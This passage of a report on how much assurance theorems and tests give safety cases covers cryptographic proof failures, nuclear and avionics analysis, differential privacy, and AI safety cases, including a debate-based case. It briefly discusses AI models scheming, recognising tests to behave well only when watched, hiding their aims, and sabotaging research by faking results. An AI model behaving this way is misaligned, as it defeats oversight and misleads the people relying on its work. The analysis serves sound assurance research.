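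In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker within range could make a phone install the same key twice. This reset the counter, so the phone reused old values and the attacker could decrypt its traffic. The attacker never learned the key, and the 2005 theorem remained true. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green blames the gap between the proofs, since researchers had examined the handshake and the encryption separately but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together.

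Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide the problem. The proof left out the properties of the encryption, ignored most of the counters, and treated the handshake as a fixed sequence in which no message is repeated.

The first repairs were informal, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around them. Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model and used an automated prover. Without the patches, their model reproduced the known attacks, which is a good test that the 2005 model would have failed. With two patches, one of which stops a device from resetting the counter of a key already in use, they proved that the keys stay secret. They warn that the proof does not cover mistakes in individual products. A flaw in some Wi-Fi chips had already exposed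 data in a way that the standard does not allow.

In safety-case terms, the bounded quantity did not match the claim, because the theorem was about the key and users wanted their messages to stay private.

### Wrong proof: OCB2 and Adam

OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) describe OCB2 as widely believed to be secure because of its proofs. They noticed a small gap in the proof while re-reading it for teaching. The proof relied on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet.

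Researchers who believed OCB2's design was sound tried to repair its proof and instead found a practical way to forge messages. They reported that the attack did not break confidentiality, but within three weeks other researchers had extended it to recover entire messages. The standards body began removing OCB2. Small changes to the design make a correct proof possible, and the attacks do not work on the versions before and after OCB2.

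The proof had stood for 14 years and was the main reason for trusting the method, so its failure discredited the method. Adam's proof also failed, but Adam is still one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks.

The optimizer Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In 2015, Kingma and Ba published a proof that it converges on convex problems, which have a single valley. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi et al., 2019) identified an error in the proof and showed that, for each of a wide range of constant settings, there is a simple convex problem on which Adam never reaches the best solution.

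Suppose the gradient is 4 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The three gradients sum to 2, so the algorithm should follow the large one. But if the running average has a short memory, Adam scales all three steps to roughly the same size. The two small gradients then outweigh the large one, and Adam moves steadily in the wrong direction.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, AMSGrad. Tran and Le (2019) found in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that its proof also had a mistake, because it treated settings that change over time as equal. They supplied a new proof and a further variant of the algorithm. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite having weaker guarantees.

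People kept using Adam after an error was found in its convergence proof, because it trained their networks well. The theorem had never covered those networks, since it assumes a convex problem and theirs are not convex. An assessor can test any theorem in a safety case by asking what the developer would change if the proof turned out to be wrong. If the developer would change nothing, the theorem was not supporting the case.

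### Wrong number: loose security reductions

Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions, which show how to turn any successful attack into a method for solving a mathematical problem widely believed to be hard. A reduction is tight if solving the problem this way takes about as much computation as the attack. If it takes far more, an attack that needs little computation could exist even if the problem is as hard as people believe.

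A well-known example is a signature scheme called full-domain hash, which Bellare and Rogaway analysed in 1996. The signer converts a message to a large number with a hash function and then applies a secret RSA key. The proof shows how to use a forger to break RSA. The method hides an RSA problem in one of the forger's hash calculations and succeeds only if the forgery uses that one. A forger who runs for t steps can make up to t such calculations, so the method succeeds about once in t attempts. Breaking RSA this way therefore takes about t × t steps.

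Suppose that breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key takes 2^80 steps, the conventional estimate when such keys were common. Then t² is at least 2^80, so t is at least 2^40. An ordinary computer can perform 2^40 simple steps in minutes, so at this key size the proof gives almost no assurance that forgery is hard.

In 2000 Coron reduced the loss to about 2.7 times the number of signatures the forger has seen. For a billion signatures, the limit rises to about 2^49 steps. A 2,048-bit key, conventionally rated at 2^112 steps, raises the limit to about 2^80. A developer can therefore make up for the looseness with a longer key, though signing will be slower.

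Koblitz and Menezes questioned the practical value of cryptographic security proofs in a series of papers beginning with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004. They objected that people cite non-tight theorems to support key sizes at which the theorems guarantee very little. Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that they had misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research in the field.

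The looseness of a security proof can come from the proof technique or reflect a real weakness in the system. In 2003 Katz and Wang obtained an almost tight proof for full-domain hash by having the signer add a single bit to each message before hashing it. One bit is unlikely to make forgery more than a billion times harder, so the looseness in the earlier theorems probably comes from the proof technique. But in 2011 Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar described a case where the looseness reflected a real attack. Some systems give each user an 80-bit key for authenticating messages, and the proof loses a factor equal to the number of users. With a million users, an attacker can find some user's key in about 2^60 steps instead of 2^80.

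Even a non-tight proof can rule out some design errors. If an RSA signer skipped the hash function, anyone could multiply two signatures together to get a valid signature on the product of the two messages. This forgery takes one multiplication, so it is ruled out by a theorem that forgery takes at least 2^40 steps, provided RSA is hard and the hash function behaves like a random one. The same theorem could support a claim that the scheme has no structural flaw that makes forgery easy, but not a claim that forgery takes 2^80 steps. CPO's bound in Safety Gym could not support even the weaker kind of claim, because at normal step sizes it permitted every possible constraint cost.

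### Success: pessimistic accident analysis in nuclear power

In 1974 US regulators set rules for what must happen if a reactor's coolant pipe breaks. Operators had to calculate the highest temperature the metal tubes around the fuel would reach, and show that it stayed below 2,200°F (1,204°C) so that the tubes would not become brittle and break up. The calculation had to use pessimistic assumptions, such as that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure.

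The resulting temperatures were upper limits, and later experiments in a small test reactor in Idaho produced much lower ones. The gap did not matter for licensing, because a reactor passed if its upper limit was below 2,200°F. A regulator could check each prescribed input without trusting the operator's judgement about how an accident would unfold.

However, the looseness restricted how much power operators could draw from a reactor that was probably safe at higher levels. In 1988, after years of experiments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic calculations as well, if the operator estimated their uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. This approach became known as "best estimate plus uncertainty".

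A common version draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the accident simulation 59 times and takes the highest temperature. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all possible runs would give a lower temperature. The arithmetic is the same as for the pharmacy's 59 messages.

The newer method gives a more useful number but needs more evidence to support it. The 59 runs cover only the uncertainties that the analyst included, and their results depend on how accurate the simulation is, so regulators require comparisons with experiments. The old method's pessimistic inputs left room for some errors that nobody had thought of.

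Neither method helps with an accident that the analysts have not considered properly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, coolant escaped through a small valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. Until then, safety analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and their pessimistic assumptions about those breaks did not ensure a pessimistic analysis of small leaks.

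### Success: time limits in aircraft software

A flight-control computer runs its tasks on a fixed schedule, and each task must finish before its time slot ends. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on each task's running time, called the worst-case execution time. Measuring many runs is not enough, because the slowest combination of inputs and memory contents may never occur in testing.

Static analysis tools calculate an upper limit on a program's running time from the compiled code and a model of the processor. They work out how long each piece of code could take, then find the slowest path through the program. Suppose a loop runs at most 100 times, and each pass takes 2 microseconds if its data are in fast memory and 10 if they are not. If the tool cannot determine which applies, it has to allow 1,000 microseconds, even if the loop never takes more than 210. That limit is good enough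 if the slot is 2,000 microseconds long. The excess wastes processor time but does not weaken the safety argument.

Airbus used a tool of this kind, aiT, for safety-critical software on the A380. The method works well partly because engineers design the software to suit it. They set a fixed limit on the number of iterations of every loop, avoid features that are hard to analyse, and run a known program on a known processor. An assessor can check all these assumptions before the aircraft flies, and an onboard timer can detect a task that overruns.

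The assumptions became harder to meet when manufacturers began to put several processor cores on one chip. Programs on different cores compete for the same memory, so a limit calculated for a task running alone may no longer hold, even though the theorem behind it is still correct. In guidance published in 2016, an international group of certification authorities asked developers to identify this interference and account for it.

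### Success: a language model with a privacy guarantee

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including a sequence in the training data can therefore raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most about 7.4p + δ.

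A bound with a factor of 7.4 is enough to protect secrets that are hard to guess, though it would be little use for a common event. Suppose one training sequence contains a random 16-digit number, and an attacker studies the model and makes a single guess. The guess would be right with probability 10^−16 if the sequence were left out of the training data, and with probability at most about 1.1 × 10^−10, or one in nine billion, if it were included. Nearly all of this limit comes from δ, and the true risk may be far lower.

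The calculation holds only if the number appears in one sequence. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. Applying the guarantee seven times raises the limit to about one in 50,000. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages has no useful protection, which is reasonable for public knowledge but not for a private detail that many people have copied.

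Google published the noise level, batch size and number of training steps, so others can recalculate ε. It also sampled the data in the way its privacy calculation assumes. As a further check, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and tested whether it continued with the next 50. The model reproduced none of them, exactly or approximately, while every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages. If the passages were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the model would reproduce fewer than about three in a million such passages.

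This test is weaker than the audit by Tramèr and colleagues, who added an unusual example and looked for any trace of it. A model could leak whether a passage was in its data without reproducing the passage, so the test might have missed a moderate error in the noise, though it does make a gross failure unlikely.

The guarantee also came with a large loss of accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that 40% of the factual statements in VaultGemma's answers on scientific topics were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 3. The two models differ in more than privacy, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose VaultGemma for a medical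 service would have to show in the safety case that its extra factual errors are acceptable, and the privacy theorem is not evidence for that.

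## How much confidence can a doubtful proof and a finite test support?

Even when an assessor has a theorem and clean test results, the theorem's assumptions may be false for this system, as they were for the privacy code that added too little noise, and the tests may have missed a failure. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how high the failure rate could still be given these doubts. It also shows that checking a theorem's assumptions is often more useful than tightening its limit.

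### Testing alone

The pharmacy's limit from 59 clean messages comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 5% for p, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent trials. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

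Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Aviation regulators ask for roughly that level, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating it on a single machine would take more than 340,000 years of running without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

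Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for its first failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely use more than ten.

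Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (the assessor's beliefs before the test), does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no particular beliefs and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. In one of their examples, an assessor concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test raised the chance by only about four percentage points.

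### Clean results in AI evaluations

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers' tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to these prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean replies multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

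An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than an ordinary prompt. Suppose a red team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. However, this calculation requires knowing the red team's two success rates, and a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails.

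The rule of three also needs a value for n, the number of independent trials, and published results often do not give a usable one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, so neither count is a number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a count or rounding rule might not mean zero failures.

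### A proof whose assumptions may be false

Suppose a theorem limits a system's failure rate to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and an assessor is 95% sure that they do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to handle the remaining 5%, which is to suppose that the system always fails when the assumptions are false:

chance of failure ≤ 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.0001%

Tightening the theorem's limit to one in a billion lowers the result to 5.0000001%, which makes no practical difference. Raising the assessor's confidence from 95% to 99% lowers the result to about 1%.

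This 5% describes what the assessor knows about the next request, not how often the system will fail in the long run. Over a million requests, the system will probably fail about once or not at all, but it could fail constantly.

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the general formula. An assessor who has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y can safely use x + y − xy as the chance of failure. They wanted to check a habit they had seen in real safety cases, where engineers gather evidence for a strong claim, then state a weaker one and treat it as certain. Under the formula, this requires very high confidence in the stronger claim. For example, to claim a failure rate of one in a thousand, the assessor must be 99.91% sure that the rate is at most one in ten thousand.

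A fallback reduces the damage much more than a tighter theorem does. If a pharmacist would catch 98% of the errors even when the theorem's assumptions are false, the 5% falls to about 0.1%. But the 98% has to hold in those cases. If oddly worded messages break the theorem's assumptions, they may confuse the pharmacist too.

### Two legs and a shared weakness

Engineers call an argument two-legged when two separate lines of evidence, such as a proof and a test, support the same claim. A British defence standard recommended such arguments in 1996 but, as Bishop and colleagues note, did not specify how much confidence the extra leg adds. In 2007 Littlewood and Wright used a network of linked probabilities to model an argument with one leg from testing and one from verification.

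How much confidence the proof and the test support together depends on whether they share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof is misleading and a 10% chance that the test is. If these doubts are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.5%. If the test is always misleading when the proof is, the chance is 5%, the same as for the proof alone, so the test adds no confidence.

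For example, a developer might prove that a filter blocks every overdose of any drug on a list, then test the filter with prompts generated from the same list. Neither the proof nor the test covers a drug missing from the list. Prompts written by pharmacists who have never seen the list would make a much better test to pair with the proof, even if there were fewer of them.

Redundant components have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that having separate teams write the same program made systems more reliable in experiments, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so if one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

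*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies the risks of agents that act over many steps, cites a 2020 bound that does not assume that safety layers fail independently. Suppose a system fails only when both of its safety layers fail, and each layer passes 3,000 separate tests, which supports a failure-rate limit of one in a thousand. Multiplying the two limits would give one in a million. The bound gives one in 2,000, because the two layers might fail on exactly the same requests.

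*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through the example of a care robot whose safety layers partly share one language model. In its illustrative figures, the three layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the robot is safe only when all three work, independence makes little difference, since the chance that it is safe is 78.7% with independence and at least 77% without it. If one working layer were enough, the chance of failure would be 0.04% with independence but could be as high as 5% without it. The paper assumes a 0.4% chance that all three fail together, which is ten times the figure under independence.

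### A part that may be perfect

A proof can also support the claim that a component has no faults. In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems with two channels, one complex and one simple enough to be "possibly perfect". If the complex channel fails on one request in 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that the simple one has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given request is at most one in 10,000.

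The two figures can be multiplied here because whether the design has a fault doesn't depend on which request comes next. Two failure rates can't be multiplied like this, since a difficult request may cause both channels to fail. The assessor's doubts about the two figures can still be linked, for example if the same inexperienced team built both channels, but this matters less if the one in 1,000 figure is well established.

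Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine the probability that software has no dangerous faults with a record of operation without failures. Suppose an assessor gives a car's control software a 50% chance of having no dangerous faults, and a fleet then runs for a year without a dangerous failure. The chance of another year without one, with the same fleet, is above 80%, whatever the assessor believes about how often faulty software would fail. If the initial belief is 90%, the chance is above 95%. A single dangerous failure would show that the software has a dangerous fault, and the argument would no longer hold. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because engineers would normally reconsider the whole design after such a failure.

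This method suits a short program that checks a language model's output better than it suits the model itself, because nobody has a good reason to believe a large neural network has even a modest chance of never making a mistake.

### How a believed guarantee reduces testing

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses the prior that fits them and gives the worst answer. The most damaging possibility is a system that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have a good chance of passing the tests, so the worst prior is often not the one that looks most pessimistic. If the assessor assumed that a faulty system fails every time, for example, a single clean test would prove that this one is sound.

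Suppose a hospital tolerates one failure per 1,000 requests from a filter that blocks dangerous dosing advice. A theorem limits the failure rate to y if its assumptions hold, and an assessor is sure of this with probability 1 − x. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y, and probability x on some higher rate z. After n clean tests, the chance that the next request fails is then:

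[(1 − x) × y × (1 − y)^n + x × z × (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − z)^n]

The assessor uses whichever z makes this largest. The table shows how many clean tests bring the formula's result down to one in 1,000.

| Belief that the theorem applies | Tests needed if its limit is 1 in 2,000 | Tests needed if its limit is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 4 |
| 95% | 38 | 19 |
| 90% | 79 | 39 |
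| 50% | 557 | 279 |

With no theorem and a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the hospital would need 998 clean tests. A guarantee can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed if the hospital is confident in it, but the reduction shrinks quickly as that confidence falls. With the looser theorem, a drop in confidence from 99% to 90% multiplies the number of tests needed by about eleven.

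At 90% belief in the theorem's assumptions, making the bound 500 times tighter reduces this hospital's testing from 79 to 39. Halving the doubt, by raising belief to 95%, reduces it to 38 even with the loose bound.

The theorem's limit, y, still has to be below the tolerance, because the worst-case result never falls below y, however many tests the filter completes without a failure. If the theorem allowed one failure in 500, this method could not show that the filter meets the hospital's tolerance of one in 1,000 unless the assessor stated a further belief, such as some chance that the filter has no faults.

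Seven tests provide little evidence by themselves. A system that fails one time in eight has about a 39% chance of passing all seven, so nearly all the confidence in the first row comes from the assessor's initial belief, which has to rest on evidence other than the tests. The result is also an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and it does not establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

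The uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) asked how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 requests. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602 runs. When they kept only a few of the beliefs that a uniform prior implies and took the worst case for the rest, it was 46,861. They also show that if an assessor has stated just one belief, as in the hospital example, a single failure removes all assurance, and later successes cannot restore it.

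All of these figures assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor cannot rule out dependence and the other evidence is weak, more clean runs can eventually lower the assessor's cautious confidence. If the runs are perfectly correlated, one success guarantees all the others, so a long clean record is stronger evidence of perfect correlation than of independent runs with the same failure rate.

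Kaur describes a version of this for AI. A model that recognises a test might decide once to behave well and then apply that decision to every prompt. In that case, 100,000 clean replies would give little more information than one, because they would all reflect the same decision.

### One mistake in a hundred

The tolerated failure rate has to reflect how people use the system and how bad a single failure can be. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. With a million requests, a 1% limit allows up to 10,000 expected failures a day. The count also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful replies or also includes nonsense and missing refusals.

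Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Buhl and colleagues restrict their debate sketch to such settings. If the 10,000 failures are clumsy meeting summaries, users can correct them and the developer can retrain the model. Even a loose limit on average error may then be enough, and so may a loose limit on total regret, the accumulated shortfall that the debate sketch bounds.

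Suppose the system changes patients' prescriptions with nobody checking, and a single wrong change can kill. A 1% limit on errors is useless here, since it allows 10,000 potentially fatal changes a day. To keep the chance of any fatal error below 1% across a million prescriptions, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 100 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without an error.

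A regret limit has the same weakness as any limit on an average. A limit of 500 units of harm over a million decisions averages 0.0005 units per decision, but it would still be met if a single decision caused all 500.

Doubt about a theorem's assumptions is also more dangerous when a single failure would be a disaster, because the developer may not learn that the assumptions are false until the disaster happens. In a low-stakes setting, a rising error rate can reveal this while the damage is still small.

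When the evidence for a component's reliability is in doubt, sometimes the best response is to require less reliability from it. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree on whether the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

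### Where do the probabilities come from?

One objection is that nobody can know whether a theorem's assumptions have a 90% or a 99% chance of being true, and Strigini and Povyakalo partly agree. They note that people judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon see the results, as weather forecasters do, but experts on critical software see few systems and rarely learn the systems' true failure rates.

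Confidence falls further when an argument needs many such judgements to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, namely whether a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could be this confident in judgements about an uncertain future, but they note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might support more confidence.

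Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a method that begins with specific doubts, called defeaters. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. For instance, a successful emergency shutdown drill is poor evidence if staff might ignore the procedure in a real emergency. The developers must answer each defeater by changing the system, finding new evidence or revising the argument. In Barrett and colleagues' account, if the developers can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported.

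Barrett and colleagues recommend that the search include people who want to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which an outside review found a risk of accidental launch. The assessor puts probabilities on the remaining doubts only after this search. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes the method, adds that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. An earlier guide, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expects assessors to settle many doubts by qualitative judgement.

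This order of work is better than starting with numbers, because an engineer can investigate a specific doubt, such as "the list of drugs may be incomplete", but not a figure like "95% confident". But it can't remove every doubt. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer who relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. The developer would need to assess the risk from any remaining doubt about the monitoring, which is hard to do for attacks nobody has imagined.

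The hospital can still use the arithmetic without inventing a probability, by working backwards to find how likely the assumptions would have to be to support the safety claim. With 38 clean tests and the looser theorem, they would have to be about 95% likely to hold. With no tests, the figure rises to 99.95%, and if the assessor would not defend that to a critic, the theorem alone is not enough.

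## What part do theoretical guarantees play in AI safety cases today?

AI developers' published safety arguments rely mainly on tests, experience with earlier models and expert judgement. Proposals for future systems rely more on theorems, but those proposals depend on assumptions that nobody yet knows how to establish.

### What published cases rest on

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies collected up to August 2025. Empirical evidence, such as test results and red-teaming, is the most common kind, used explicitly in roughly 40 studies, compared with about 15 for formal methods, eight for comparisons with another system and six for evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. Formal methods here are techniques, such as model checking and theorem proving, which show that a system has a specified property. None of the review's seven categories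 is specific to bounds from learning theory.

The review also found that many cases do not define an acceptable level of risk. They often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline, without showing that the baseline is safe. A bound would be of little use in such a case because there is no acceptable level to compare it with.

Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. Its four supporting sub-claims draw on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training processes used for the current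 models, and an assessment of the models' alignment. The claims use words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low", and none states a numerical limit or names a theorem.

A theorem about training would help most with the sub-claim about training processes. A trust-region bound would not be enough, because it limits the average reward or cost after an update, and a model could keep both steady while hiding its aims. The report's list of limitations includes models recognising tests and capabilities or tendencies changing suddenly with scale. Either would also undermine a confidence limit computed from test results.

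Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. An outsider can check a proof by reading it, but would need access to the models and their training records to check whether "somewhat unlikely" is the right phrase.

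Work from the other two companies also relies on measured behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which a training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model failing their tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

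### A safety case built on debate

The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues, published in May 2025, was the first detailed one to use theory about training as its central evidence. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

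People cannot easily check such work, so the developers train the model through debate. Two copies argue over whether an answer is right, breaking the dispute into smaller and smaller questions, and a judge (a model that simulates human judgement) decides only the last one. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
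2. In any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an "asymptotic guarantee". The guarantee applies to a model that has more or less finished learning the game, and no theorem establishes how long that takes for a real neural network. The table separates the claims a proof could support from the rest.

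| Claim | What a proof could support | What is left to experiment or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training reached equilibrium | Models that play the equilibrium exist and need only a realistic amount of computing power | Training found such models, and they did not hold back |
| 2. Equilibrium play is mostly correct | A short debate gives nearly the same answers as one that explores every argument | The full debate would reach the truth, and the judges have no serious systematic biases |
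| 3. The error rate stays low in use | A limit on total harm, if retraining works as planned | Retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| 4. Errors are tolerable | The likely number of bad actions, given the error rate | The number of bad actions that sabotage would take |

### What the debate theorem requires

The main obstacle to the second claim is the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these sub-claims is false. But finding a false one requires factoring the number. If that is infeasible, as it may be, the honest debater cannot point to the flaw.

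*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover earns its reward mainly by picking a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the estimator can assign a little doubt to every sub-claim, and the prover cannot gain by picking any of them.

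The drawback is that a little doubt about each step can also defeat a correct argument that needs every step to be right. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments, meaning those with low sensitivity. An argument has sensitivity s if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most e changes the conclusion with probability at most s × e. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the argument concludes that most did. Reversing that conclusion means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies), so s is 4. Where no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's answer, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

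The theorem states that the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training comes close enough to equilibrium. For a debate with d levels, "close enough" means that neither side could raise its expected reward by more than ε/s^(d+1). The theorem also requires that, for all but the same tiny share of questions, there is a stable argument whose sub-claims the prover can answer.

With s = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the theorem would limit the error rate to 5%, provided training comes within about 0.0000024 of equilibrium on a reward scale from −1 to 1. With ten levels, training would have to come within about 0.0000000024. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one pair of debaters' average reward to within 0.0000024 would take more than a trillion debates, and this would still not rule out a better strategy. The 5% limit might be good enough for a low-stakes use, but nobody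 could confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. Trust-region theory has a similar problem, since its guarantees of improvement apply only to steps far smaller than developers take.

The July 2026 version of the debate paper also notes that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. A developer relying on this safety case would have had to withdraw the second claim until someone repaired the proof, whereas Adam's users could ignore the error in its convergence proof because the algorithm worked anyway.

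### A stronger protocol and a gap in the guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the corrected paper, then introduced a simpler protocol. The first debater, Alice, states which of her sub-claims are true. The second debater, Bob, can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from a standard calculation, and the debate continues on that one.

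Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the conclusion holds if at least 50 do. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support it, and a random pick from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of finding one of those. The rules forbid her from arguing that exactly 50 papers support it, because a single error could then change the result and Bob might have to check all 50.

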